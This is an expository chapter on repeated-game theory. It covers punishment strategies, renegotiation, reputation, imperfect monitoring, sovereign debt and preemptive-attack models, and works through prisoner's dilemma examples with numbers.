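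The round of sabotage gives each player 1 − 2 − 20 = −21. Adding the discounted value of renewed cooperation, 27, makes the punishment worth 6 at its start, less than the 10 from permanent defection. The tolerated bonus therefore rises from 16 to 19.6. Both players would also carry out the threat, because cooperation follows it. A player who defected without sabotaging in that round would get −19 and then face the punishment again, for a total of −13.6 rather than 6.

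Abreu developed this stick-and-carrot punishment in an earlier paper on oligopoly, a market with a few large firms. The blog post *A note on Abreu (1986)* by yyasuda (2010) quotes the main results. After a single harsh period, the firms return to the most collusive output that the punishment can sustain. This threat is more severe than "Cournot-Nash reversion", the oligopoly version of grim trigger, in which firms permanently return to the quantities they would choose in a single round of competition.

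Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive weapons and star wars*, apply the idea to two nuclear powers. They object to grim trigger because the first massive exchange would probably leave nobody to fight an endless war. In their model, each country chooses how intensely to attack, and the single round is a prisoner's dilemma. A first strike leads to one round of mutual attacks, and peace then returns provided both countries carry them out.

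Peace can last in this model if δ is at least z/4, where z measures how much a country gains from its own strike relative to the damage from an equally intense enemy strike. With the same payoffs, the threshold under permanent war would be z/2. The threat of one round of war can sustain peace at a lower δ because the countries can attack harder in that round than they would in the one-round equilibrium, and twice as hard at the threshold. But the model assumes that peace is worth as much after the war as before it, which is hard to believe of a nuclear war.

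The plain prisoner's dilemma has no harsher punishment than permanent mutual defection, which already holds both players to their minimum of 1 per round. Permanent mutual defection is therefore an optimal penal code, and 16 is the largest bonus at which any credible threat can deter defection. To deter it at a larger bonus, the players would have to change the game, for example by gaining a way to do more damage or by putting up a deposit that a defector forfeits.

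### Starting afresh or doing penance

A punishment can be subgame perfect even if both players would agree to abandon it, because subgame perfection only requires that neither would abandon it alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that this omission matters whenever players can talk after a defection.

Suppose Row has taken the bonus and grim trigger now prescribes mutual defection forever, which is worth 10 to each player. Row suggests that they forget the defection and cooperate again, which would be worth 30 to each. Column would gain by accepting. But if Row foresees this agreement, Row loses nothing later by defecting, so defecting pays even without a bonus. Farrell and Maskin see an inconsistency in the usual argument, since it is odd for players who both believe cooperation can last to give it up merely because one of them once cheated.

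Shortening the punishment still leaves both players with a reason to call it off. At the start of five rounds of mutual defection, each player can expect about 21.8, less than the 30 from starting afresh. Players have the same incentive under any punishment that consists of mutual defection.

To rule out such threats, Farrell and Maskin define a *weakly renegotiation-proof* equilibrium as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which no history leads to a continuation that both players like less than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails because it has one continuation worth 30 to each player and another worth 10 to each. Defecting in every round passes because it has only one continuation, so it offers nothing better to switch to. This is one reason for the word "weakly". Their stronger test also compares an equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones.

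*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986; journal version 1989) shows that players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation, even when they can renegotiate, by using a punishment that benefits the punisher. This disproved Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only repeated mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The punishment is a penance in which Row, after defecting, cooperates for a set number of rounds while Column defects. Row gets 0 and Column gets 5 in each of these rounds. Then both cooperate again. If Row defects during the penance, the penance starts over.

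Take a bonus of 10 and a penance of six rounds. If Row defects, Row gets 15 at once, then nothing for six rounds, then 3 per round. The total is about 29.35, slightly less than the 30 from steady cooperation, so Row does not defect. Two further checks show that the threat would hold up if Row defected anyway:

- At the start of the penance, the rest of the game is worth about 15.9 to Row. If Row defects in that round instead, Row gets 1 and then has to start the penance again, for a total of about 15.3. Row does better to serve it.
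- Column can expect about 39.4 from the penance and the cooperation that follows. An immediate fresh start would be worth 30. If Row proposes one, Column refuses.

Penance also deters more than mutual defection of the same length, because the defector loses R − S = 3 in each round instead of R − P = 2. At δ = 0.9 the tolerated bonuses are:

| Rounds of punishment | Mutual defection | Penance |
|---|---|---|
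| 1 | none | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 15.6 |

With a single round of penance, cooperation survives a bonus of up to 0.7, the same as with tit-for-tat, because the defector gets the sucker's payoff once in both cases. Under penance, though, the defector accepts the retaliation without hitting back, so the players don't end up taking turns defecting, and the threat is credible. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues propose a strategy called Payback, which, like penance, resembles tit-for-tat but is sustainable in equilibrium. When they reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which players' moves sometimes went wrong, Payback accounted for most of the support that tit-for-tat had seemed to have.

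Ten rounds is the longest unbroken penance that Row would serve at δ = 0.9. With eleven, the rest of the game would be worth about 9.4 to Row at the start, less than the 10 Row could get by defecting forever. The players can close the small gap between 15.6 and 16 by adding an occasional round of penance later on, so renegotiation does not lower the maximum bonus here. Farrell and Maskin withdraw the earlier claim in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a short reply to van Damme, and confirm that, in general, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation at exactly the same discount factors at which it is subgame perfect.

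Penance has its own drawback, which is that the victim can gain from being cheated. In the example with a bonus of 10, Column gets 0 in the round when Row defects, then a stream worth 39.4 as of the next round. At the time of the defection, this is worth about 35.4 to Column, more than the 30 from uninterrupted cooperation. If outsiders cannot easily tell who defected, Column has a motive to accuse Row falsely. The players also need a rule for rounds in which both defect. In Farrell and Maskin's construction, player 2 does the penance in that case, which is enough for a proof, but player 2 might be hard to persuade.

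Outside the prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation can limit cooperation much more. Farrell and Maskin's general condition requires a pair of actions for punishing each player. The pair must hold the offender below the cooperative payoff, even if the offender responds as well as possible, and give the other player at least as much as cooperation does. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, corrected an error in one step of their proof, so the condition still guarantees that sufficiently patient players can sustain the cooperative outcome.

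Two firms that compete by setting quantities can meet this condition at the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they compete by setting prices, each needs almost a third. The condition is harder to meet under price competition because the punishing firm has to earn a profit while keeping the offender's profit low, and the offender can usually undercut it slightly and take its customers. The punishing firm has to choose prices at random to prevent this. Two equal firms can still share the monopoly profit, but a very unequal division that grim trigger would sustain may fail if the owners can renegotiate.

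A research summary from the University of Cambridge, CERF (2025), makes the same distinction for a newer model of renegotiation between two players. Renegotiation matters in games where only a punishment that wastes value can sustain cooperation, but it "has no bite" in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the players do need a defector who is willing to be exploited for several rounds and a shared understanding of who owes whom. Grim trigger requires neither, so two players who cannot talk may find it easier to use.

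## Reputation: how one defection becomes a stream of losses

So far, we have assumed that the victim notices a defection at once and is the only one who punishes it. A shop that cheats a departing tourist loses no future business from that tourist, but it may lose a lot from people who hear the story. We usually call this damage to the shop's reputation. "Reputation" has two meanings, which affect the break-even sum differently.

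### A record or a belief

Reputation can mean a record of what a player has done, which other players consult before they move. Grim trigger uses a record of only whether the player has ever defected. Even if everyone already knows what Row wants and how patient Row is, the record matters because the other players' strategies depend on it. A credit blacklist works the same way.

Reputation can also mean a belief about what type of player someone is. Kreps and Wilson (1982) observe in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that people often try to become known as "tough" or "benevolent", although this does not happen in some models of games with a fixed number of rounds. When they add a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs, a player who might be tough has a reason to act tough, because others will draw conclusions from it.

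In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) applies this idea to trust. One person has to decide whether to rely on another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. A false friend has a reason to behave like a real one for a while, because good service builds trust, which brings better opportunities for betrayal. The false friend betrays when the stakes are high enough for the immediate gain to exceed the value of staying trusted.

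Suppose Column thinks Row is equally likely to be a friend, who never defects first, or an opportunist. If an opportunist would defect in this round with probability 1/2, a cooperative move raises Column's estimate of the chance that Row is a friend from 1/2 to 2/3. A second cooperative move under the same conditions raises it to 4/5, while a defection in either round lowers it to zero.

Cooperation provides this evidence only when an opportunist might have defected. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the threat of permanent punishment, an opportunist would also turn down a bonus of 5. So a hundred cooperative rounds with that bonus on offer would leave Column's estimate at 1/2, and Column would learn nothing about how Row would respond to a bonus of 20.

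The two meanings also differ after a defection, because players may agree to ignore a reputation that is only a record. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated games in which one player informs another, and examines the rule of never again believing someone who has lied once. Like grim trigger, this rule is vulnerable to renegotiation. All the equilibria that survive renegotiation leave the listener clearly worse off than the best equilibrium when renegotiation is impossible.

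A change of belief is harder to negotiate away. If Column now expects Row to cheat at the next good opportunity, Column avoids Row for self-protection, and an apology that any opportunist could offer doesn't help. But the change in belief causes a large loss only if Column had been relying on Row's good character. If the threat of punishment is enough to keep an opportunist honest, Column can keep dealing with Row after learning that Row is one.

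Building a reputation also takes time, which a player may not have. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2025) studies games in which the players' own actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. For example, a monopolist might want to become known for fighting off competitors, but the first successful competitor could drive it out of the market. Luo shows that reputation can then be worthless even to a very patient player whose every move is visible. It regains its value if the future still matters enough after accounting for the chance of exit, and if the other players respond in the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs.

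### Defections that others notice late, miss or forget

The tolerated bonus of 16 in the running example depends on Column noticing every defection before the next round and never forgetting it. If the damage takes time to appear, as with a secret discount or a hidden weapons programme, Row can defect several times while Column still cooperates.

Suppose Row can defect for k rounds before Column reacts. Row gains T − R in each of those rounds and collects the bonus once. The per-round loss, L, starts only after k rounds, so

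tolerated bonus = [δ^k L − (1 − δ^k)(T − R)] / (1 − δ).

With k = 1 this gives 16, as before. With k = 3, the three gains of 2 points are worth 5.4 today and the later losses 14.6, so the largest bonus at which cooperation survives falls to about 9. Delay lowers this limit because the defector gains for more rounds and the losses start later. With a delay of six rounds the limit is only 1.3, and with seven cooperation fails even without a bonus.

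Column may also miss a defection. If Column notices with probability q and then defects forever, Row's expected later losses are 18q, so cooperation survives a bonus of up to 18q − 2, or 7 when q = 1/2. This assumes that Row can tell whether Column has noticed. If Column hasn't, Row goes back to cooperating when q = 1/2, because the bonus is gone and another 2 points are not worth an even chance of losing 18. If q is below 1/9, cooperation fails even without a bonus.

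Losses may also shrink as memories fade. Suppose Row loses 2 points in the round after the defection, and the loss then shrinks by a fifth each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of each loss is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times that of the one before, so the total is 1.8/(1 − 0.72), or about 6.4, and the tolerated bonus is about 4.4. The expected total is the same if the loss stays at 2 but there is a one-in-five chance after each round of punishment that everyone forgets and cooperation resumes.

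More patience makes up for some of these weaknesses but not for others:

| How others observe a defection | Tolerated bonus at δ = 0.9 | Tolerated bonus at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| At once, always, and for ever | 16 | 196 |
| After three rounds | 9.2 | 188 |
| Half the time | 7 | 97 |
| At once, but the loss fades by a fifth each round | 4.4 | 7.5 |

A three-round delay hardly matters to a very patient player. Fading memory weakens deterrence much more, because the tolerated bonus can then never exceed 8, the same limit as with five rounds of punishment. A reputation system in which memory of a defection fades quickly therefore gives little protection against a large one-off gain.

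In Li and Lukyanov's *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (2025), forgetting some defections does not increase cooperation, even though it gives people a second chance. Each player in the model has two matches, one when young and one when old, with different partners. Anyone who defects against a cooperator gets a public mark, and honest players refuse to cooperate with a marked partner. Forgetting clears some of these marks at random.

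The opportunists in this model cooperate when young only because a clean record lets them exploit their second partner. A larger share of honest players makes cooperation more likely when the gain from defecting is moderate, but can make it less likely when the gain is large enough for several equilibria to exist.

### False alarms

A record can also show defections that never happened. Edward Green and Robert Porter built the standard model of this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In the model, a few firms agree to limit their output to keep the price high, but each firm can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

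The firms respond with a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a set number of periods and then resume the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the firms know that weak demand causes every price war. They have to go through with each one anyway, because otherwise any firm could overproduce and blame the low price on demand.

In the running example, suppose both players always see a real defection, but in 5% of cooperative rounds they also see a defection that did not happen. Either one leads to permanent mutual defection, which is worth 10. The value of cooperating, V, is then

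V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

or about 23.8 instead of 30. Defecting is still worth 14 + B, so the tolerated bonus falls from 16 to 9.8. Punishing for only ten rounds raises V to about 25.5 but lowers the tolerated bonus further, to 6.6.

The problem gets worse when a single signal reflects many people's behaviour. Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) gives the examples of a market price and the pollution level in a common water source. One person's behaviour barely changes either, so it has little effect on whether a punishment starts. If the only available punishment hurts everyone equally, incentives to cooperate in a large group disappear unless 1 − δ shrinks almost exponentially as the group grows, so in practice the group has to find out who did what.

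### Punishment by third parties

When people do know who defected, others besides the victim may react. Suppose Row plays the running game with five partners in every round, and all five will defect forever once Row has cheated any of them. If Row can cheat only one before the others find out, the gain is 2 + B and the later losses are worth 5 × 18 = 90, so the tolerated bonus rises to 88.

If Row can cheat all five partners in the same round, Row does better to do so, since all five will be lost anyway. Cheating the other four adds 8 points to the gain, so the largest bonus at which Row still cooperates is 80. But if each partner offers a separate bonus, the gain and the losses both grow fivefold, and the limit is only 16 per partner, the same as with a single partner.

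Bernheim and Whinston proved a general version of this last result in a 1990 study of firms that compete in several markets. Wolitzky explains that the number of markets makes no difference if the markets are identical, payoffs add up across them, and everyone sees every move. Third parties therefore help most when the large gain is available in only one relationship but the losses extend to many.

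Wolitzky describes a study of informal loans in two Lima shantytowns that fits this pattern. Karlan and colleagues asked residents whom they spent time with and whom they had borrowed from. In their model, a chain of friends between borrower and lender vouches for the loan, and a default destroys the friendships along the chain. The amount a chain can secure depends on its weakest friendship, and the researchers found evidence for this in who borrowed from whom.

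A defector whom nobody can recognise is much harder to punish. Suppose everyone meets a random partner each round and sees only what that partner does. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that cooperation is possible even then through contagion strategies, in which each player cooperates until a partner defects and from then on defects against everyone. Defection spreads from the first victim to later partners, then to their partners, and eventually reaches the original defector.

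This deters defection less in larger groups. With four players and δ = 0.9, cooperation in the running example survives a bonus of up to about 12.6, if only the first defector in the group can collect it. With 100 players, the limit is only about 1, by a rough calculation, because the defector still meets mostly cooperators for the first six rounds or so. At any fixed discount factor, a player gains by defecting once the group is large enough. But the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so the patience needed to sustain cooperation grows slowly with the size of the group.

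Contagion also requires victims to defect in turn. A patient victim may prefer to keep cooperating, because passing the defection on hastens the breakdown for everyone, including the victim. Ellison solves this by softening the punishment, for example by restarting cooperation at random times, until a player is just indifferent about starting a contagion. A victim then does better by passing the defection on, because cooperation is already breaking down. A large first-mover bonus makes this balance harder to achieve, because the punishment must outweigh the bonus for the first defector, while victims who pass the defection on get no bonus.

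Wolitzky thinks these results are too optimistic about large groups. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya found that if each player has a small fixed chance of being someone who always defects, the average payoff in a large enough anonymous group stays close to that of mutual defection at every discount factor. Recognising partners helps if each pair meets often, because each pair can then use grim trigger separately. If pairs seldom meet, players who see only their own partners' moves learn too little to sustain cooperation.

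Gossip can supply the missing information. If partners tell each other what they know about everyone else's standing before each round, people can learn about a defection long before they meet the defector. In this theory, cooperation in a large community depends on people having names and talking about each other.

### New names

A defector's record is attached to a name, so a defector who can easily get a new name can escape the record. On many websites, for example, a banned or badly rated user can sign up again. A cheat who can do this never does worse than a newcomer, however harshly the community treats known cheats.

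If newcomers get the same treatment as everyone else, Row can defect, change names and return to a relationship worth 30 points. Row gains 2 points each time even without a bonus, so no threat to punish the old name can sustain cooperation.

The community can respond by making newcomers cooperate for a time while established members defect. If this lasts five rounds, a cheat who returns under a new name gets nothing for those rounds, and the tolerated bonus is 9.1, the same as with five rounds of penance for a known defector. But honest newcomers also get nothing for five rounds, so joining is worth about 17.7 to them, compared with 30 if the community trusted them from the start.

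Friedman and Resnick (2001), whose result Wolitzky reports, show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If players sometimes make mistakes and can change names freely, there is a limit on how much the community can gain from cooperation, however patient its members are. Simple dues bring the community close to that limit.

### When the defector can invest the gain

The per-round loss also depends on whether the defector can replace what the others withdraw. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) make this point about loans to small countries in *Sovereign Debt*. A foreign lender can seldom seize a government's property at home, and a common explanation is that governments repay so that they can borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff argue that this motive alone cannot support any lending.

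Their argument starts from several premises:

- The country is too small to affect the world interest rate, and foreign investors compete for its business.
- Creditors cannot seize its foreign assets, block its trade or punish it in any other way. They can only refuse to make new loans that depend on its reputation.
- After a default, the country can still put money abroad and buy insurance there if it pays in advance. Courts in the investors' countries make sure that those investors keep their side of the contract.
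- The country's future output has a finite value today, which rules out borrowing ever more to pay off old loans.

Suppose a country owes 100, the most it will ever owe, at 5% interest. Its lenders expect it to pay 25 this year and borrow 16 next year. Interest would raise the debt to 105, and the payment would reduce it to 80. Next year, interest would raise it to 84, and the new loan would bring it back to 100. Instead, the country defaults, puts 20 of the 25 into a foreign account, and is 5 better off this year. Next year the account holds 21, so the country can withdraw that instead of borrowing 16, and it is again 5 better off.

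The country can continue this way forever. The account always holds the difference between 100 and what the country would have owed, so it never runs out. The country gets the same protection against bad years as before and saves the interest on 100 every year. Lenders can foresee that the country would default once its debt reached 100, so they won't let it borrow that much. The same reasoning applies to any lower limit, so the country can't borrow at all.

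Bulow and Rogoff prove this for uncertain incomes too, where the country buys contracts that pay out more in bad years. They conclude that lending to small countries depends on legal rights and other direct sanctions. They also cite historical studies in which countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on their repayment records, although defaulters typically had to settle old debts before getting new loans.

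The prisoner's dilemma sum leaves out such substitutes because Row gets only P after defecting. If Row could use the proceeds to replace half of what it loses when cooperation ends, the per-round loss would fall from 2 to 1 and the tolerated bonus from 16 to 7. If Row could replace all of it, nothing would deter defection. Estimating L in a real case therefore requires finding out what the defector could buy elsewhere, and at what price.

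Bulow and Rogoff discuss some limits of their argument. A default might damage a country's wider relations, for instance by setting off a trade war. Fear of this could support lending, but only up to the cost of the trade war. If changing lenders is expensive, that cost can also support some debt. The country might also be unable to buy insurance against the exact shocks that the loans covered. Bulow and Rogoff doubt this matters much, since many of those shocks also affect prices in world markets.

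Kletzer and Wright question the premise about courts in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (1998), objecting that Bulow and Rogoff let the defaulter's new financial partners make binding promises that the country cannot make. In Kletzer and Wright's model, nobody can force anyone to pay. A borrower that misses a payment gets no further loans until it pays enough to give the lender the gains from resuming the relationship. If a rival lender steps in before then, the original lenders offer the borrower terms that make it worthwhile to cheat the rival. Potential rivals who foresee this stay away, so borrowing can continue without legal enforcement.

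Like penance, this "cheat the cheater" punishment survives renegotiation because it benefits the injured party. Kletzer and Wright argue that it fits the historical record, in which most defaults led to rescheduled or partial payments and the borrower and lender kept dealing with each other. The argument depends on whether foreign banks would reliably honour the defaulter's deposits, because if they would, the country could save as Bulow and Rogoff describe.

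Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009) reply to a different part of the argument by modeling a whole economy of borrowers and lenders, in which the interest rate adjusts and the only penalty for default is losing the ability to borrow. Debt can exist in their model because the interest rate is low enough for borrowers to roll over what they owe indefinitely. In the numerical example, the country gained 5 a year by defaulting because that was the interest on 100, so at a zero interest rate it would gain nothing.

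### Evidence from eBay

On eBay, buyers and sellers often deal with each other only once, so a dishonest seller mainly risks losing other buyers who read the ratings. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers' histories and found that weekly sales grew by 5% on average before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards.

If those rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would rise to about 163 without the negative rating and fall to about 43 with it. One complaint can lead to losses far larger than the sale that caused it. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall comes from buyers reading the rating, because a seller whose service is getting worse would attract complaints and lose customers anyway.

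Later negative ratings arrived 25% more rapidly than the first and had much less effect on sales. We would expect this if a seller with a clean record has more to lose and so takes more care to protect it. Once the record has a blemish, further cheating loses the seller fewer sales, while the gain from it stays the same. But buyers may also be more willing to complain about a seller others have already criticised.

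Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have decided to leave and then stopped bothering with good service, as in Sobel's account of cashing in on a reputation. Others may have left because bad ratings had ruined their business.

The ratings were not always honest. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and gave their own soon afterwards, especially when both ratings were negative. Cheated buyers who feared a negative rating in return had a reason not to rate the seller, which left the defection unrecorded. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers receive ratings, probably because of this problem.

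## Fear that the other player will defect first

So far, players have defected mainly for the gain, but they may also defect because they fear that the other player will do it first. A first-mover bonus adds to this fear because it usually comes at the other player's expense. When one shop wins customers by cutting its prices first, the other shop loses them. An army that strikes by surprise gains mainly by destroying the forces the enemy would have used to fight back.

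The break-even sum leaves this harm out, because it takes the other player's cooperation for granted.

### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could be drawn into a fight that neither wants. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence. Two business partners are in the same position if each could run off with the firm's assets and suspects the other is considering it.

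In Schelling's simplest model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some known probability of attacking anyway, perhaps through irrationality or by accident. If this probability is 0.2 for both, neither attacks on purpose. If it is above 0.5 for either side, the other does better by attacking, and both attack.

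Schelling was looking for a "multiplier" through which each side's fear of the other's fear would turn a small risk of war into a large one. This model doesn't have one, and the risk either stays as it was or becomes a certainty. Both sides know the two probabilities, so if neither justifies an attack, both can see this and have no further reason to fear one.

Each player's fear of attack can increase the other's when both depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A side that becomes more afraid of attack sets its system to react to weaker evidence. It is then more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both would gain by agreeing to make their systems less sensitive, but neither can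 easily check the other's settings.

Schelling also shows that a player can benefit from losing the ability to attack by surprise. He compares the players to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on the firm's vault, so that neither can empty it alone. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them, because otherwise they can't do business together.

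### Two motives for attacking

Schelling's two sides agree on all the numbers. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study what happens when they don't quite agree. In their model, two groups decide in every round whether to keep the peace or attack. If both keep the peace, each gets π and the game continues. If either attacks, war begins, and each group gets a total that covers the whole war, discounted to the round in which it starts:

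- F for launching a surprise attack
- W for attacking at the same time as the other group
- S for suffering a surprise attack.

F is larger than W, and W is larger than S. (S is a total here, not the sucker's payoff for a single round.)

Lasting peace is worth π/(1 − δ). If a group is sure the other will keep the peace, it gains F − π/(1 − δ) by attacking, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the *predatory incentive*. If it is sure the other will attack, it gains W − S by attacking too. This *preemptive incentive* is always positive.

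If both groups know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, lasting peace is an equilibrium exactly when neither has a positive predatory incentive:

F ≤ π / (1 − δ).

W and S make no difference, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects an attack.

Now suppose that the value of peace varies a little from round to round, and each group estimates it with a small error that the other can't see. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the resulting uncertainty about the other side's action *strategic risk*. As the variation and the errors shrink towards zero, two equal groups can sustain peace only if

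F + W − S < π / (1 − δ).

The payoff from peace must therefore exceed the payoff from a surprise attack by more than the preemptive incentive. A temptation to attack that is too weak to start a war by itself can start one if a player also fears that the other will attack first.

Even when this condition holds, war remains an equilibrium, just as mutual defection does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

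### Why fear matters even when errors are tiny

Fear still matters even when each player's estimate is almost perfect. In the running example with a bonus of 15.5, just under the limit of 16, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 + 15.5 + 9 = 29.5. If cooperation continues, the later rounds are worth 27. Suppose that mutual cooperation in the current round is usually worth 3 but very occasionally much less, and that each player's estimate of this value may be off by a hundredth of a point.

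If Row estimates that the current round is worth less than 2.5, Row defects whatever Column does, because 27 plus that amount is less than 29.5. Suppose Row's estimate is 2.51. If Column cooperates, Row gains only 0.01 by cooperating. But Column's own estimate may well be below 2.5, in which case Column will defect and Row will lose a point by cooperating. So Row defects at 2.51 too. Column can work this out, which makes it risky to cooperate at 2.52, and the same reasoning repeats for successively higher estimates.

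This reasoning stops only at 3.5, where the gain from cooperating with a cooperator equals the loss from cooperating with a defector. An ordinary round is worth only 3, so both players defect. With a bonus of 10, the same reasoning starts at −3 and stops at −2. An ordinary round is well above that point, so cooperation can last.

Smaller errors add more steps to the reasoning but don't change where it stops. Whatever the size of the errors, a player whose estimate is exactly at the stopping point thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and so puts the chance of an attack at one half. With a bonus of 10, both players' estimates in an ordinary round are far above the stopping point, and neither expects an attack.

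Schelling's players avoid this spiral because they know each other's probabilities exactly, so each can see that the other has no reason to attack. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, each player may have a good estimate and still be unsure what the other has seen.

### The tolerated bonus when the victim is harmed

To apply the condition to the running example, we need the three war totals under grim trigger. Chassang and Padró i Miquel get such totals in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008) by adding the payoff from the round of the attack to the discounted value of permanent conflict. At δ = 0.9, the later rounds are worth 9, so F = 5 + B + 9 = 14 + B, W = 1 + 9 = 10 and S = 0 + 9 = 9.

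With complete information, cooperation requires 14 + B to be at most 30, so B can be at most 16. Strategic risk adds the preemptive incentive of 1, so 15 + B must be less than 30 and B must be less than 15. The reduction is small because the victim of a first defection does only one point worse than if both players had defected.

This changes if the first mover's bonus is subtracted from the victim's payoff. S is then 9 − B, and the preemptive incentive rises to 1 + B. The bonus now counts twice, because it increases both the gain from defecting first and the loss from being defected against. The condition becomes 15 + 2B < 30, so the limit on B is 7.5, less than half of what the break-even sum gives.

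If the victim loses H points beyond the usual sucker's payoff, cooperation requires B + H to be less than 15. A surprise attack that destroys twice as much as the attacker gains would end cooperation once the bonus reaches 5. A surprise price cut that mostly attracts new customers would leave the limit close to 15.

### The same condition as risk dominance

The condition also follows from a simpler comparison that doesn't mention noise. Suppose each player considers only grim trigger and permanent defection. Row's totals at δ = 0.9 are:

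| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Row always defects** | 14 + B | 10 |

When B is below 16, this small game has two equilibria in which both players make the same choice. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance* as a way to compare such equilibria. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. Grim trigger passes this test if

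½ × 30 + ½ × 9 > ½ × (14 + B) + ½ × 10,

which simplifies to B < 15. These four totals are the value of peace, S, F and W, so the test is the same as Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition for equal players.

We can also express it as a threshold for the discount factor. Let E be the preemptive incentive, which is 1 in the running example plus any extra harm to the victim. Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting by δL/(1 − δ) − G, where G is the one-off gain and L the per-round loss. Risk dominance requires this amount to be greater than E. Solving for δ gives

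δ > (G + E) / (G + E + L).

This is the break-even formula with the preemptive incentive added to the one-off gain. Without a bonus, G is 2, E is 1 and L is 2, so the threshold is 0.6, compared with 0.5 in the break-even sum. A bonus of 10 with no extra harm raises the threshold to 13/15, or about 0.87, so cooperation passes at a discount factor of 0.9. If the victim also loses those 10 points, the threshold rises to 23/25, or 0.92, and cooperation fails at 0.9.

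### Weapons and fear

Chassang and Padró i Miquel developed their model to explain conflicting evidence about deterrence. They note broad agreement that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace between the Cold War powers and that the spread of semi-automatic weapons feeds civil wars in Africa. The break-even sum can't explain this difference, because more weapons on both sides make war more painful, which lowers F and should make peace easier to sustain.

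With strategic risk, more weapons help sustain peace only if they reduce F + W − S. More weapons also lower S, the payoff from suffering a surprise attack, and if S falls by more than F + W does, peace becomes harder to sustain.

For example, suppose the bonus is 10, with no extra harm at first. Each side's weapons count for 1.5 times their number when it strikes first and half their number when the other side surprises it. A side suffers 10 points of damage if it faces an effective force of more than 100.

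| Weapons on each side | Who suffers the damage | F | F + W − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody | 24 | 25 |
| 80 | The victim of a surprise attack | 24 | 35 |
| 120 | The victim, or both sides if they attack at once | 24 | 25 |
| 250 | Anyone who fights, including a surprise attacker | 14 | 15 |

Peace is worth 30. It can last with 60 weapons on each side but not with 80, where only the victim of a surprise attack faces more than 100. With 250 weapons on each side, a surprise attacker suffers the damage too, which makes peace safer than it was at the start. F never rises, so someone who looked only at the temptation to attack would miss the danger at 80.

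Chassang and Padró i Miquel reach the same conclusion with a more general damage function. Extremely destructive weapons make peace easiest to sustain, while weapons of intermediate power can trigger war if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. This may explain the contrast between nuclear weapons and guns, but they don't test the explanation on data from wars.

The companion paper examines the effect of one side acquiring a defensive system, such as a missile shield. With complete information, the shield makes peace harder to sustain because it also protects an aggressor against retaliation. With strategic risk, it also makes its owner less afraid of a surprise attack. But it reduces the incentive to preempt only through its effect in the first round of a war, whereas it helps an aggressor in every round of retaliation. If the shield does not reduce what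 an enemy gains by a surprise attack, it makes peace easier to sustain only if it helps the victim of such an attack much more than it helps in an ordinary round of war: more than ten times as much at δ = 0.9, and more than a hundred times as much at δ = 0.99.

A defensive alliance avoids this problem if the ally fights only when its partner is attacked first. The alliance raises S without making it more attractive for the partner to start a war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore find that joining one always makes peace easier to sustain under strategic risk if the ally can tell who attacked first. If the ally can't tell, the alliance works like a shield and may do harm.

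### Unequal strength

With complete information, peace becomes harder to sustain when one side grows stronger, because that side is more tempted to attack. But inequality in strength can also reduce both sides' fear, and with it their incentive to attack preemptively. A much stronger group has little to lose from a surprise attack, and a very weak one will lose whether or not it strikes first.

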